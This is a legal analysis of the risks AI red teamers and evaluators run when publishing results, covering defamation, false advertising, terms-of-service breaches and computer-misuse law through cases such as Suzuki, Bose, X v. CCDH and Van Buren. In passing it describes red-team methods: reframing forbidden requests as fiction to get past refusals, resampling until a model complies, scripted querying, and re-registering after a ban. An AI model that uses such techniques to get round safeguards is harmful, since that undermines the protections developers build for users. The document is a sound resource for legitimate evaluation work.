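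Suzuki sued for $60 million in April 1996, after the magazine's anniversary issue recalled discovering that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". In May 2000 a federal judge in California ruled for Consumers Union without a trial, because she thought no reasonable jury could find clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed her decision by two votes to one in June 2002. The full court declined to rehear the case over the objections of eleven judges, and the Ninth Circuit issued an amended opinion, *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2003). The Supreme Court refused to take the case in November 2003.

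Judge Wallace Tashima, who wrote the main opinion, thought a jury could infer from the timing of the course change, the repeated runs, and the remarks and cheering on the test videotape that the testers had wanted a particular result. Consumers Union also had a possible financial motive, because it had borrowed heavily for a new headquarters and had used the Samurai story to raise money. Tashima acknowledged that Consumers Union's own account, that it was a sceptical watchdog acting in good faith, was plausible too. At that stage he had to read the evidence in Suzuki's favour, so he did not find that anyone had rigged the test.

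Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the eleven dissenters, replied that the 1988 article had told readers the Samurai passed the usual course and the testers then made it harder. He argued that the First Amendment would protect even a rating done with a Ouija board, as long as the magazine disclosed its method. He also pointed out that NHTSA had later considered using Consumers Union's manoeuvre in its own rollover tests. Kozinski has the much stronger argument about the original article, but the passages he quoted from it did not mention that one driver had needed fifteen runs.

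Judge Susan Graber, whose vote decided the case, thought only two statements should go to a jury, both from 1996. The anniversary issue said the Samurai rolled over "easily", but a jury could find that the testers had to work to make it roll over. A background paper said Consumers Union had developed the harder course because it had discovered the car's tendency to roll over, but a jury could find that it designed the course to create that tendency. The anniversary claim was a photo caption, while the original article had described the tests in about 6,500 words. An evaluator may take more legal risk in a one-line reminder of an old finding than in the report that first explained it.

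Suzuki and Consumers Union settled in July 2004, before any trial. Consumers Union paid nothing and retracted nothing, and Suzuki gave up the right to sue again over the same claims. In a joint statement, Consumers Union said that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily", and that it had never meant the Samurai rolls over easily in routine driving. It agreed not to mention the tests or the lawsuit in advertising or fundraising, but could still discuss them in its articles. By then it had spent more than $5 million on its defence, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

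### Which testing choices are evidence of malice

Red teamers constantly choose prompts after seeing results. When a model refuses a request, they rewrite it and try again, and the final test set often consists of the versions that worked. Kozinski described the change of course as what any conscientious researcher would do after suspecting a fault, and the same is true of rewriting prompts if the evaluator discloses it. Rewriting becomes evidence of malice if the evaluator writes that it fixed the prompts in advance, or that they are typical of what users ask, while its own messages show staff searching for failures.

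Comparisons between models need more care. NHTSA warned that a course tuned to one vehicle may not be the worst case for another. Similarly, an evaluator might refine prompts for weeks against one developer's model and then run them once on its competitors' models. The first model would probably look worst even if all the models were equally easy to break. A ranking based on that test would mislead customers unless the evaluator explained how it made the prompts.

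Repeated sampling can change a result just as much. George Ball, a lawyer for Suzuki, complained to the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the testers "kept testing until they got it to tip up". A chatbot may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of complying each time it receives a forbidden request. An evaluator that sends each request twelve times, and counts it as a failure if any answer complies, should expect a failure rate of 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. The nonprofit in the example report could therefore have got its figure from a model that behaves exactly as its developer said. The calculation assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed and that each attempt is independent, which wouldn't be quite true of real requests.

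Trying each request twelve times can be a sensible test, because someone who wants dangerous information won't give up after one refusal. But a reader of "the model complied with 31% of requests" would assume one attempt per request. If the evaluator knew the single-attempt rate was 3% and left out the number of attempts, the developer would have good evidence that the evaluator knew the sentence was misleading.

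Reporting only the worst run is even riskier. If five runs of the same test produce compliance rates of 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 31%, "31% in the worst of five runs" is accurate, but "The model complied with 31% of requests", with no mention of the other runs, presents an outlier as the normal result. The other four results in the evaluator's files would be strong evidence that it knew the statement was misleading.

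An evaluator who tests an outdated version has usually done nothing wrong. Developers update their models so often that a finding may be out of date by the time anyone reads it, but a report that gives the version and the test date remains true. Consumers Union went further and bought and tested the newer Samurai before publishing. The legal risk is greater when an evaluator learns that the developer has fixed a fault but keeps describing it in the present tense, or leaves the old score on a leaderboard under the current model's name.

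An evaluator should also answer specific criticism of its method. Tashima approved of most of Consumers Union's reply to NHTSA, which disputed the regulator's crash statistics in detail. But Consumers Union had not addressed the criticism about the driver's influence, and he thought a jury could treat that silence as deliberate avoidance of the truth. Kozinski objected that every experiment has some possible source of error. That is fair, but an evaluator can reduce the risk with little work. If a developer complains that the grading software mistakes refusals for compliance, the evaluator can check a hundred answers by hand and publish the result.

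### False advertising under the Lanham Act

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, allows businesses to sue over false or misleading statements about products in commercial advertising or promotion. A developer would much prefer this claim to trade libel because the developer does not have to prove actual malice, and an honest mistake can be enough for liability. Courts accept this stricter rule because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising and sellers usually know more than anyone else about what they sell.

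That reasoning doesn't fit a university lab that publishes a benchmark, and the statute doesn't cover it. *When Do Sponsored Product Reviews Become Advertising*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, sets out the Ninth Circuit's test. The defendant must have engaged in commercial speech, in competition with the plaintiff, to persuade consumers to buy the defendant's goods or services. An evaluator should not rely too much on the word "competition", because the Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that a plaintiff does not have to be the defendant's direct competitor.

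A developer that promotes its own model with a chart of its rivals' failures is plainly advertising. A company that sells safety filters is probably advertising too when it publishes a red-teaming report whose last page recommends its filter. An evaluator that sells consulting is harder to classify, because almost anyone who publishes research hopes to benefit from it, and an economic motive alone does not turn a report into an advertisement. But if the evaluator repeats the 31% figure on a sales page, it is using the figure to sell something, and a mistake there carries more risk than the same mistake in the report.

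The most relevant ruling, *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), came from a dispute over paid ratings. The supplement maker Ariix alleged that NutriSearch, which publishes a guide to nutritional supplements, had secretly rigged its ratings in favour of a competitor, Usana. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Revives False Advertising Case Involving Product Review Site* reports the allegation that Usana's payments made up more than 90% of the author's income. Judge Lee held for a divided Ninth Circuit panel that a guide rigged in this way would be commercial speech, so the First Amendment would not bar a Lanham Act suit. The panel sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether NutriSearch had meant to sell its own goods or services, since the ratings seemed designed to sell Usana's. Ariix later got past this difficulty by arguing that the reviewer had acted as Usana's agent, as Tushnet (2023)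 explains in *Agency liability theory satisfies commercial advertising or promotion requirement*.

A leaderboard that sold its top place to a developer would be in much the same position. The ruling in *Ariix* depends on secrecy and rigging, so an evaluator that discloses a developer's grant and grades every model by the same rules should not be at risk from it. But an evaluator that takes money from one developer and ranks that developer's rivals will probably have to show that the money did not affect the scores.

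Bose also sued under the Lanham Act, arguing that Consumers Union had misdescribed its magazine by promising ratings as free of bias as possible. Seligson, the Consumers Union engineer who tested the speakers, held a patent on a loudspeaker that might have competed with Bose's. The claim failed because the court found that the patent had not influenced the review. An evaluator that advertises its independence while hiding a stake in a rival developer could find such a claim harder to defeat.

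### Tortious interference

Tortious interference means deliberately and wrongfully disrupting someone else's contract or business relationship. A developer might add this claim when a customer leaves. It would usually have to show that the evaluator knew about the relationship, intended to disrupt it or knew that its actions would do so, and used improper means, such as a false statement. An evaluator that publishes a report to the general public rarely knows which contracts it might affect. Writing to the developer's customers and urging them to cancel is riskier, although telling them the truth is not normally improper.

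Developers can't get around the First Amendment by suing for tortious interference instead of defamation. In *Unelko v. Rooney* (1990), a manufacturer sued over the broadcaster Andy Rooney's remark that its windscreen treatment "didn't work". The Ninth Circuit applied the same constitutional limits to trade libel and tortious interference as to defamation, and Rooney won because the manufacturer lacked adequate evidence that the remark was false. In the example report, nothing suggests that the nonprofit knew about the $20 million contract, so an interference claim would probably fail.

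### Tracing the $20 million contract to the false words

Caffrey's ruling on damages in *Bose* shows how a court might calculate special damages. In the first four months of 1970, Bose sold 55% more of its speaker systems than in the same months of 1969. After the review, its growth fell to 20%. Caffrey estimated that Bose had sold 1,098 fewer systems than it would have without the article. Some customers may have stayed away because of a comment about the speaker's power requirements, which Bose had not proved false, and others may have bought a cheaper Bose model. He therefore attributed 75% of the shortfall, or about 824 systems, to the statement about wandering instruments. At a profit of $129 each, that came to $106,296. He added $9,000 for half a year of Dr. Bose's salary, because Dr. Bose had spent half his time for a year answering the review. The higher courts overturned the judgment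 because Bose had not proved actual malice, so they did not have to decide whether the calculation was sound.

The developer in the example lost one large contract rather than hundreds of small sales, so its evidence is easier to collect. It can ask the customer's purchasing staff why they left. It would need to show that they had seen or heard about the report and would otherwise have signed. It would also have to subtract from the contract price what it saved by not providing the service. Bose received $300 from dealers for each system and kept $129 after variable costs. At the same margin, the lost profit on a $20 million contract would be $8.6 million.

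The developer then has to connect its loss to the false part of the report. Suppose the 31% result is accurate and only the sentence "the developer's safety figure is false" is wrong. If the customer left because 31% of forbidden requests got through, the developer can recover nothing for trade libel, even though it lost the contract because of the report. It needs evidence that the word "false" was a substantial factor in the customer's decision, though not necessarily the only one. Consumers Union's remark about wandering instruments was one of the most damaging in its review, but the nonprofit's most damaging statement is probably the accurate 31% result.

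The developer's best witness would be a purchasing manager who says, "We expected some failures under red teaming, but we couldn't work with a supplier that published a false safety figure." That testimony would link the lost contract to the accusation that the developer published a false figure. It would also show that the customer lost trust in the company rather than the model, so it would help the defamation claim at least as much as the trade libel claim. For either claim, the developer would probably still need to prove actual malice.

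The nonprofit could weaken its position by keeping all its prompts secret. Consumers Union refused to tell Bose which recordings its listeners had used, so Bose couldn't play them for customers to show that the instruments stayed in place. Caffrey relied on that refusal when he found that the review had caused lost sales. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the nonprofit can share them in confidence with the developer, which can then rerun the test and answer its customer's questions.

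## Breach of contract: terms of service, confidentiality and bans on publishing

An evaluator can report a model's answers accurately and still have broken a contract to get them. Under California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, a developer suing for breach must show that it had a contract with the evaluator, that it met its own obligations, that the evaluator broke a term, and that it suffered a loss as a result. A red teamer will often have to concede everything except the loss. X (formerly Twitter) failed on that point when it sued a nonprofit that had criticised it. That case is probably the closest so far to a developer suing an uninvited evaluator.

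### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, prohibit users from trying to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) ban "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures". A red teamer who gets past a refusal by asking for a poison recipe as part of a scene from a novel would probably break either contract. If the model answers the plain request, the red teamer hasn't bypassed anything but may still have broken the usage policy, which both companies make part of the contract. OpenAI's agreement for businesses contains the same ban on bypassing protective measures.

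Google's and xAI's terms are slightly less restrictive. Google's policy on generative AI, as revised in December 2024, forbade users to circumvent safety filters but allowed Google to make exceptions for educational or scientific work. xAI's policy of January 2025 exempted members of an official red team and anyone else with the company's approval. An evaluator relying on either exception should ask for permission in writing, since the company decides who qualifies. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, a model with downloadable weights, prohibited users from deliberately removing its safety measures even on their own machines.

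Bans on reverse engineering can also affect evaluators. OpenAI prohibits attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models and algorithms. This ban probably doesn't apply to asking a chatbot for a dangerous recipe, because the response shows how the model behaves rather than how it is built. It is more likely to apply to extracting a model's hidden instructions. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed warnings to people who had tried to extract the hidden reasoning of its o1 model. Marco Figueroa, who ran a bug bounty programme for AI models at Mozilla, received one and complained that the warnings got in the way of safety research.

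An evaluator with a thousand prompts will usually send them with a script. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid extracting output "automatically or programmatically", and Anthropic's forbid bots and scripts unless the user has permission or an API key, which lets a program send requests to the model. Evaluators can easily avoid this breach by buying API access, which both companies sell under separate business terms.

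Both companies also prohibit using their services to develop competing models. This ban could affect even a nonprofit if it trains a small model on a chatbot's answers, perhaps to grade future tests, and then releases it. A rival developer that publishes comparisons faces a greater risk, because it may use the same results to improve its own model.

Neither company's list of forbidden uses mentions publishing test results. But Anthropic bans conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover someone who uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to gather material for a damning report. A court might read it more narrowly, because most other items on the list concern misuse of the service, such as scraping it or using it to break into other systems.

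OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain much the same prohibitions, but European law can override some of them. Under the EU's Software Directive, a person entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works, and a contract can't take that right away. The right would be most useful to an evaluator running downloaded software. Someone who types prompts into a chatbot on the developer's servers has no copy of the program, so the right probably doesn't apply.

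### Closing an account and other remedies

OpenAI can suspend users if it determines that they have broken its terms or that their use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI". Suspended users can appeal only to OpenAI. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend access at any time without notice.

Midjourney used this power against Reid Southen, a film concept artist. In December 2023, Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator would produce near copies of frames from well-known films, sometimes from prompts that didn't name a film. According to an article that Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024, Midjourney banned him without refunding his subscription after he posted his first results. He opened another account and posted more results, and the company banned him again.

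Social media researchers faced the same problem earlier. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who studied political advertising at New York University with help from volunteers who installed a browser extension. Facebook said an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, required it to protect users' privacy. The FTC's acting head of consumer protection disputed this in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive.

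A banned evaluator has little prospect of compensation. OpenAI's terms limit its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the limit is $240. The terms set no limit on what the user might owe OpenAI.

If OpenAI wants money from an evaluator, it normally has to go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. It can still go to court for an injunction to stop "unauthorized use or abuse". Before arbitration, the two sides must spend up to 60 days trying to settle. The arbitration clause covers any claim "relating to" OpenAI's services, which might include a defamation claim over a report about them. Courts have very limited power to correct an arbitrator's mistakes, so an evaluator could lose the close review on appeal that saved Consumers Union in its dispute with Bose.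 But arbitration can be cheaper than a lawsuit, and OpenAI promises not to seek its legal fees in arbitration unless the user's claim is frivolous. New users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and an evaluator who expects to publish criticism should consider doing so.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI requires one only from businesses and organisations, and only for third-party claims. If a film studio sued OpenAI over images that a nonprofit had generated in a test, OpenAI could ask the nonprofit to cover its costs. Anthropic's indemnity also applies to individuals and covers expenses, including legal fees, related to any "breach or alleged breach". Anthropic might argue that this includes the cost of suing the evaluator, but California courts usually read such clauses as covering only third-party claims unless the wording clearly goes further.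 Even if Anthropic's clause did, a California statute applies one-sided fee clauses to both parties, so an evaluator who won could claim its fees from Anthropic.

Terms of service can sometimes help an evaluator. X sued Media Matters in several places, including Ireland, after the liberal watchdog reported on advertisements appearing beside neo-Nazi posts. X's terms required disputes to be heard in San Francisco, and a federal judge there ordered X to stop the Irish case. But Media Matters had waited about 15 months to invoke the clause (Bloomberg Law, *Media Matters' Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges*, 2025), and the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order because of the delay (Varona, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, 2025). An evaluator sued in an inconvenient place would therefore benefit from reading the forum clause in the first week.

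### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that reports on misinformation and hate speech online. When it opened a Twitter account in 2019, it accepted terms that banned "scraping", the automated copying of data from a website, without Twitter's consent. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and soon readmitted tens of thousands of banned users. In February 2023 CCDH published *Toxic Twitter*, which estimated that ten of these users would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. The report explained that CCDH had used a tool called SNScrape to collect 9,615 of their public posts.

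X also objected to two publications based on data from Brandwatch, an analytics company that had a licence to use X's posts. One, from March 2021, traced almost two thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people. The other, from November 2022, disputed Musk's claim that hate speech on the platform had fallen. X alleged that CCDH, which was not a Brandwatch customer, had borrowed a login from a Dutch foundation.

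X sued in July 2023, claiming breach of contract over the scraping, a violation of the CFAA over the Brandwatch login, and two kinds of interference with its Brandwatch contract. It called the reports misleading but did not sue for defamation. When the judge asked why, X's lawyer answered, "we simply did not bring it." X alleged that at least eight companies had stopped advertising after seeing CCDH's work and that at least five more had shelved planned campaigns, and it asked for "at least tens of millions of dollars".

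Judge Charles Breyer (2024) dismissed every claim in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc* and wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He did not decide whether the Center had broken its contract with X, because he found that X had not alleged any loss it could recover.

His reasoning started from an old limit on contract damages. In *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, a mill stood idle because a carrier delivered a crankshaft a week late. The mill's owner could not recover his lost profits because he had never told the carrier that the mill couldn't run without the crankshaft. California law likewise limits damages to losses that both sides had in mind, or could reasonably have foreseen, when they made the contract. This limit lets people estimate, before they agree to a contract, how much they might owe if they break it.

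Breyer thought that when CCDH made its contract in 2019, it could not have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter and readmit the banned users, that CCDH would report on them, and that advertisers would leave. X pointed out that its terms warned users of possible changes. Breyer replied that this reasoning would make every change foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement meaningless. He also noted that courts have long refused to award damages for injury to reputation in contract cases.

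The second ground for his decision was the First Amendment. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a public figure can't avoid the actual malice rule by suing over a publication on a claim other than defamation. The federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states applied that principle in *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), after television reporters used false applications to get jobs at a supermarket chain and secretly filmed how it handled food. The chain received $2 in damages and could not recover the sales it lost because of the programme.

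Planned Parenthood sued anti-abortion activists who had used false identities to enter its conferences and film its staff. The Ninth Circuit let it keep damages for the cost of preventing further intrusions and protecting its staff, because it would probably have had those costs even if the activists had never published the videos. Judge Breyer applied the same test to X. X's lawyer conceded that X had not alleged any loss it would have suffered if CCDH had scraped the posts and thrown them away. X was therefore seeking compensation for how advertisers reacted to a report, which the Constitution did not allow without proof of defamation.

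X then asked to add other losses to its complaint. It said its engineers and security staff had spent dozens of hours, and perhaps more than a hundred, working out what CCDH had taken, and that new defences against scraping had cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. Breyer accepted that these losses raised no First Amendment problem but found them implausible, because CCDH had collected public posts with Twitter's own search function and described how in its report. He refused to let X amend the complaint, partly because he suspected that X wanted to make CCDH spend more on lawyers.

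The CFAA claim failed because X had not alleged technological harm to a computer. Breyer struck out the contract and interference claims under California's anti-SLAPP law, which treats gathering information for a report as protected activity. He found that CCDH had not caused Brandwatch to do anything.

X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on September 30, 2026. One judge questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

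### How far the ruling protects an AI evaluator

The foreseeability argument is weaker for most AI evaluators than it was for CCDH. An evaluator that opens an account to look for dangerous answers, and publishes them three months later, would struggle to argue that it didn't expect the developer to lose business. It may even have predicted in its grant application that the report would change what customers buy. A clause that mentions "reputational harms" would help a developer argue that both sides expected such losses when they agreed to the contract.

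An evaluator can still argue that the promise it broke was about how it would use the model and was meant to prevent misuse, not to protect sales from accurate criticism. Courts also generally refuse to award contract damages for harm to reputation, which would help the evaluator. But the First Amendment argument is more reliable because it doesn't depend on when the evaluator opened the account or what it expected to happen.

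On the constitutional point, X reasonably replies that it lost measurable advertising revenue, not just its good name, and that CCDH intended this. Breyer answered that Food Lion could have measured its lost sales too. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024) that the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute filed in support of CCDH points out that a hostile motive is not enough for liability even in a defamation case. It would be odd if a company could face an easier test by leaving out the defamation claim.

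The brief also asks the Ninth Circuit not to enforce a ban on scraping against journalists and researchers working in the public interest. California courts won't enforce a contract term if a public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it, and they have refused to enforce agreements not to report securities violations and not to testify. Breyer did not rule on this argument. An AI developer would have a stronger reply to it than X, because the developer's ban on bypassing safeguards protects the public from people who want instructions for making poison, while X was trying to control access to posts that anyone could read.

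The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may matter as much as who wins. If it rules only that CCDH could not have foreseen the losses in 2019, the decision will give little protection to an evaluator who opens an account today. Breyer's ruling doesn't bind any other judge, but if the Ninth Circuit adopts the constitutional reasoning, federal courts in California and eight other western states will have to follow it.

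By the time the defence succeeded, researchers had cancelled, delayed or redirected more than 100 studies about X, according to a survey of 167 academics and researchers that Breyer quoted. Over half of those interviewed mentioned a fear that X would sue them.

### Clauses that ban reviews and benchmarks

In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's performed badly. Oracle then added a licence clause that forbade customers to publish such tests without permission. Other software companies copied the clause, and programmers call such clauses DeWitt clauses.

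Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, told its customers not to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. It cited this rule when it demanded that the magazine Network World retract an unfavourable review of its firewall. New York's attorney general sued, and in *New York v. Network Associates* (2003) a state judge ordered the company to stop using the wording. The company had presented the restriction as one of several "rules and regulations", and the judge thought this could mislead customers into believing that the law forbade them to publish a review. The case therefore didn't establish that a clearly worded ban of this kind, known as a DeWitt clause, is void.

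The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 set a broader rule. A seller's standard contract can't forbid individual customers to review its goods, services or conduct, or penalize them for doing so. Such a clause is void from the start, and the FTC and state attorneys general can act against a company that uses one. The Act covers any "performance assessment", and a benchmark of an AI model sounds very much like one.

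The Act has several limits that matter to evaluators. It protects an "individual" who is a party to the contract, so a researcher with a personal account is in a better position than a nonprofit that signed up in its own name. It applies only to standard terms that the customer had no real chance to negotiate, and it excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors. A company can still forbid disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and sue for defamation. Most importantly for red teamers, the Act does not protect the way a reviewer tested the product. A developer could not use Anthropic's wording on "reputational harms" to forbid an individual's honest review, but it could still enforce the ban on bypassing safeguards.

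In February 2017, just before a large industry conference, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sued the testing firm NSS Labs in Delaware to block the release of test results for its Falcon software. CrowdStrike had hired NSS to test Falcon privately, but NSS later obtained the software through a reseller and included it in a public comparison of security products. CrowdStrike alleged breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets, arguing that its terms forbade this kind of competitive testing. The judge refused to block the report, and NSS published it that week.

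CrowdStrike continued the lawsuit, and the companies settled in 2019. NSS withdrew its results for Falcon and admitted that its testing had been incomplete, that it had not set up the product properly and that the results were inaccurate. It closed the following year. The case shows the risk of testing a product privately for a company and then testing it publicly, because the company will suspect that the evaluator used knowledge from the private test in the public one.

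### Contract terms and copyright law

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), X sued an Israeli company that collected public posts in bulk and sold them, for breaching its ban on scraping. Judge William Alsup dismissed the case that May. X doesn't own its users' posts and has only a licence to use them. Alsup reasoned that letting X decide by contract who could copy them would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had passed. He later allowed X to bring narrower claims about interference with its servers.

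A developer that tried to stop an evaluator from quoting a chatbot's answers might face the same objection. OpenAI assigns any rights it has in the output to the user. Anthropic does the same only if the user complies with its terms, which a red teamer may not have done. Alsup's reasoning would help an evaluator much less against a claim of bypassing safeguards, because that claim concerns access to the model, not copying of its answers. Some other courts also consider a promise between two parties different enough from copyright for both to apply.

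### Contracted evaluators

A contracted evaluator can breach its contract merely by publishing, even if what it publishes is true. The main precedent is *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Two Minnesota newspapers promised a political consultant, Dan Cohen, not to name him as the source of a story, and then named him. His employer fired him the same day. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent Cohen from recovering damages, because the newspapers had broken a promise they made voluntarily and the law that enforced it applied to everyone.

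Breyer distinguished Cohen's case from CCDH's because CCDH's alleged breach was the scraping, which came before it published, while the newspapers' breach was the publication itself. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator confidential results showing that an unreleased model helps users make explosives, and the evaluator leaks them. The developer will say that its case is like Cohen's. The evaluator can reply that Cohen sought compensation for a lost job, not damage to his reputation, while the developer wants compensation because customers now think less of its product. A court could accept either argument. A developer that lost a trade secret to a rival would have a much simpler case, since that loss doesn't depend on what the public thinks.

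A developer that hired an evaluator and disliked the result would be in a weaker position. In *Compuware Corp. v. Moody's Investors Services, Inc* (Judge Alice Batchelder, 2007), the software company Compuware had agreed to pay the credit rating agency Moody's $225,000 to assess its ability to repay its debts. In August 2002 Moody's cut the rating by two levels, to "junk" status. Compuware sued for defamation and breach of contract, complaining among other things that the report left out $65 million of its investments. It lost on both claims. The federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states required actual malice for the contract claim as well as for defamation. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it was the first federal appeals court to do so.

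Moody's had sent Compuware the draft before publication. Compuware's finance chief objected to the rating but asked for only one factual correction, deleting a word from IBM's name, which Moody's made. Batchelder wrote that the offer of a review "greatly diminishes any indicia of actual malice". She disagreed with the trial judge's view that Compuware had consented to the draft by reading it, so a developer that reviews a report and objects can still sue. An evaluator gets most of the legal benefit by letting the developer correct facts and identify secrets, without offering a veto.

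METR has worked under agreements that let the developer veto a whole report and under narrower ones that let the developer redact only confidential information. An evaluator that publishes a vetoed report breaches the contract even if the report contains no confidential information. If the developer can only redact, the evaluator can still publish its conclusion, though readers may not see the evidence for it.

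Evaluators have the most bargaining power before they sign. They can define confidential information narrowly, so that it covers model architecture and customer data but not the model's answers to test questions. They can set a deadline for the developer's review, so that the developer can't delay a report until the model is out of date. The agreement can also let evaluators state how much the developer removed from the report and whether they disagree with any of the removals. A developer that refuses this last term will find it harder to present the evaluation as independent.

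No agreement guarantees that an evaluator will be invited back. A developer that dislikes a report can choose another firm for the next evaluation, and the evaluator will usually have no legal claim. The risk of losing future work may influence reports more than any confidentiality clause does, as METR's admission about unflattering claims suggests. An evaluator with several clients, or with funding that doesn't come from developers, has less reason to hold back criticism.

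### What the nonprofit in the example owes

Suppose the developer in the example uses terms like OpenAI's. The nonprofit broke the usage policy by sending 1,000 forbidden requests. If it disguised some of them to get past refusals, it also broke the ban on bypassing safeguards. If it used a script with a consumer account, it broke the ban on automated extraction. Opening a second account after the developer closed the first is probably the most damaging breach, because the nonprofit then knew that the developer objected and can't claim to have misunderstood a long contract. If it registered the second account under another name, it also broke the requirement to give accurate information.

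If each answer cost two cents to produce, the test itself cost the developer $20, and the nonprofit paid for its accounts. The developer could also claim for staff time. If two safety engineers spent a week studying how the nonprofit got its answers, their 80 hours at $100 an hour would come to $8,000. X's similar claim failed because there was nothing in CCDH's report to investigate. An AI developer has a better argument, because it can say that any user would expect it to investigate a successful attack on its safeguards. The nonprofit could reply that its published methods made most of this work unnecessary, or that the engineers were improving the product, which the developer would have had to do anyway.

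The second account could increase the damages. Planned Parenthood recovered the cost of keeping out intruders who had used false identities, and the developer might claim the cost of better identity checks on the same basis. The developer would have to show that it introduced the checks because of the nonprofit, and that the nonprofit could have foreseen this.

The lost $20 million contract is 2,500 times as large as the claim for the engineers' time. If the developer is right, the customer left because it read the report, and would have stayed if the nonprofit had run the same test without publishing the results. Under Breyer's reasoning, the developer can't recover that money for breach of contract and would have to prove defamation or trade libel instead. If the Ninth Circuit rejects that reasoning, the developer could argue that the nonprofit owes it the lost profit on the contract even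 though the 31% figure is accurate.

The developer could more easily get an injunction to keep the nonprofit off its service. That would prevent the nonprofit from testing the next version of the model, though it would not remove the report.

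## Computer misuse and copyright locks: when prompting is alleged to be hacking

An evaluator who breaks a developer's terms usually loses their account and little else. Hacking, however, is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which also lets the victim sue. Most courts now read the statute narrowly, so an evaluator who asks a chatbot forbidden questions through their own account is probably not hacking. The risk is much greater for an evaluator who uses someone else's login or returns after a ban.

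### What counts as hacking under the CFAA

The provision of the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) that matters most to evaluators forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet, and a chatbot's answer is information. A developer can use its server logs to prove that an evaluator accessed its computers and obtained information, so the dispute will be about authorization.

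A stranger who guesses a password acts without authorization, because they have no permission to use the computer at all. An employee who may use the office network but breaks into the payroll files exceeds authorized access, which the statute defines as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter.

A developer that sues must normally also show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. It can count the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data. It can count lost revenue only if the intrusion interrupted its service, so revenue lost because a critical report drove customers away doesn't count toward the $5,000. The Supreme Court has said that the statute's definition of loss focuses on technological harm, such as corrupted files, and X's claim against CCDH failed for lack of such harm.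 Other judges have let companies count staff time spent investigating an intrusion that damaged nothing.

For a first offence of obtaining information, the maximum sentence is usually one year in prison. It rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, meant to further another crime or a civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. A consultancy that sells its findings would have a harder time denying a financial motive than a charity that gives them away.

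### Van Buren and the closed gate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 from an acquaintance to look up a licence plate in a police database. The acquaintance was working with the FBI. Van Buren had a valid login, but his department allowed officers to search the database only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed Van Buren's conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that a person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits, such as particular files, folders or databases. She compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down. Van Buren was entitled to look up licence plates, so his corrupt reason for doing so was irrelevant under the CFAA. Barrett noted that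 under the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer could be committing a crime.

This reasoning helps red teamers a great deal. A developer that sells access to a chatbot has authorized every customer to use it, and a rule about what customers may ask looks like the police department's rule about why officers may search.

But in a footnote, Barrett left open whether only a technological barrier, such as a password, counts as a gate, or whether a contract or policy can count too. If a contract is enough, a developer could try wording its terms to prohibit accessing its service for red teaming. Other parts of her opinion suggest that this shouldn't work, because she objected to making criminal liability depend on whether an employer worded its rule as a limit on access or on use.

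Legal scholars disagree about what makes access to a computer unauthorized. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work judges often cite in these cases, argues that courts should look for an authentication requirement, meaning some check that the person is entitled to enter. Under that test, breaking a written rule on an open website would not be enough. In *A Trespass Framework for the Crime of Hacking* (2016), Josh Goldfoot and Aditya Bamzai argue that courts should borrow from the law of physical trespass, under which an owner can exclude people by telling them to stay out. In *Consenting to Computer Use* (2016), James Grimmelmann argues that authorization depends on what the owner consented to, and that software alone can't determine this because someone has to interpret what a technical barrier means.

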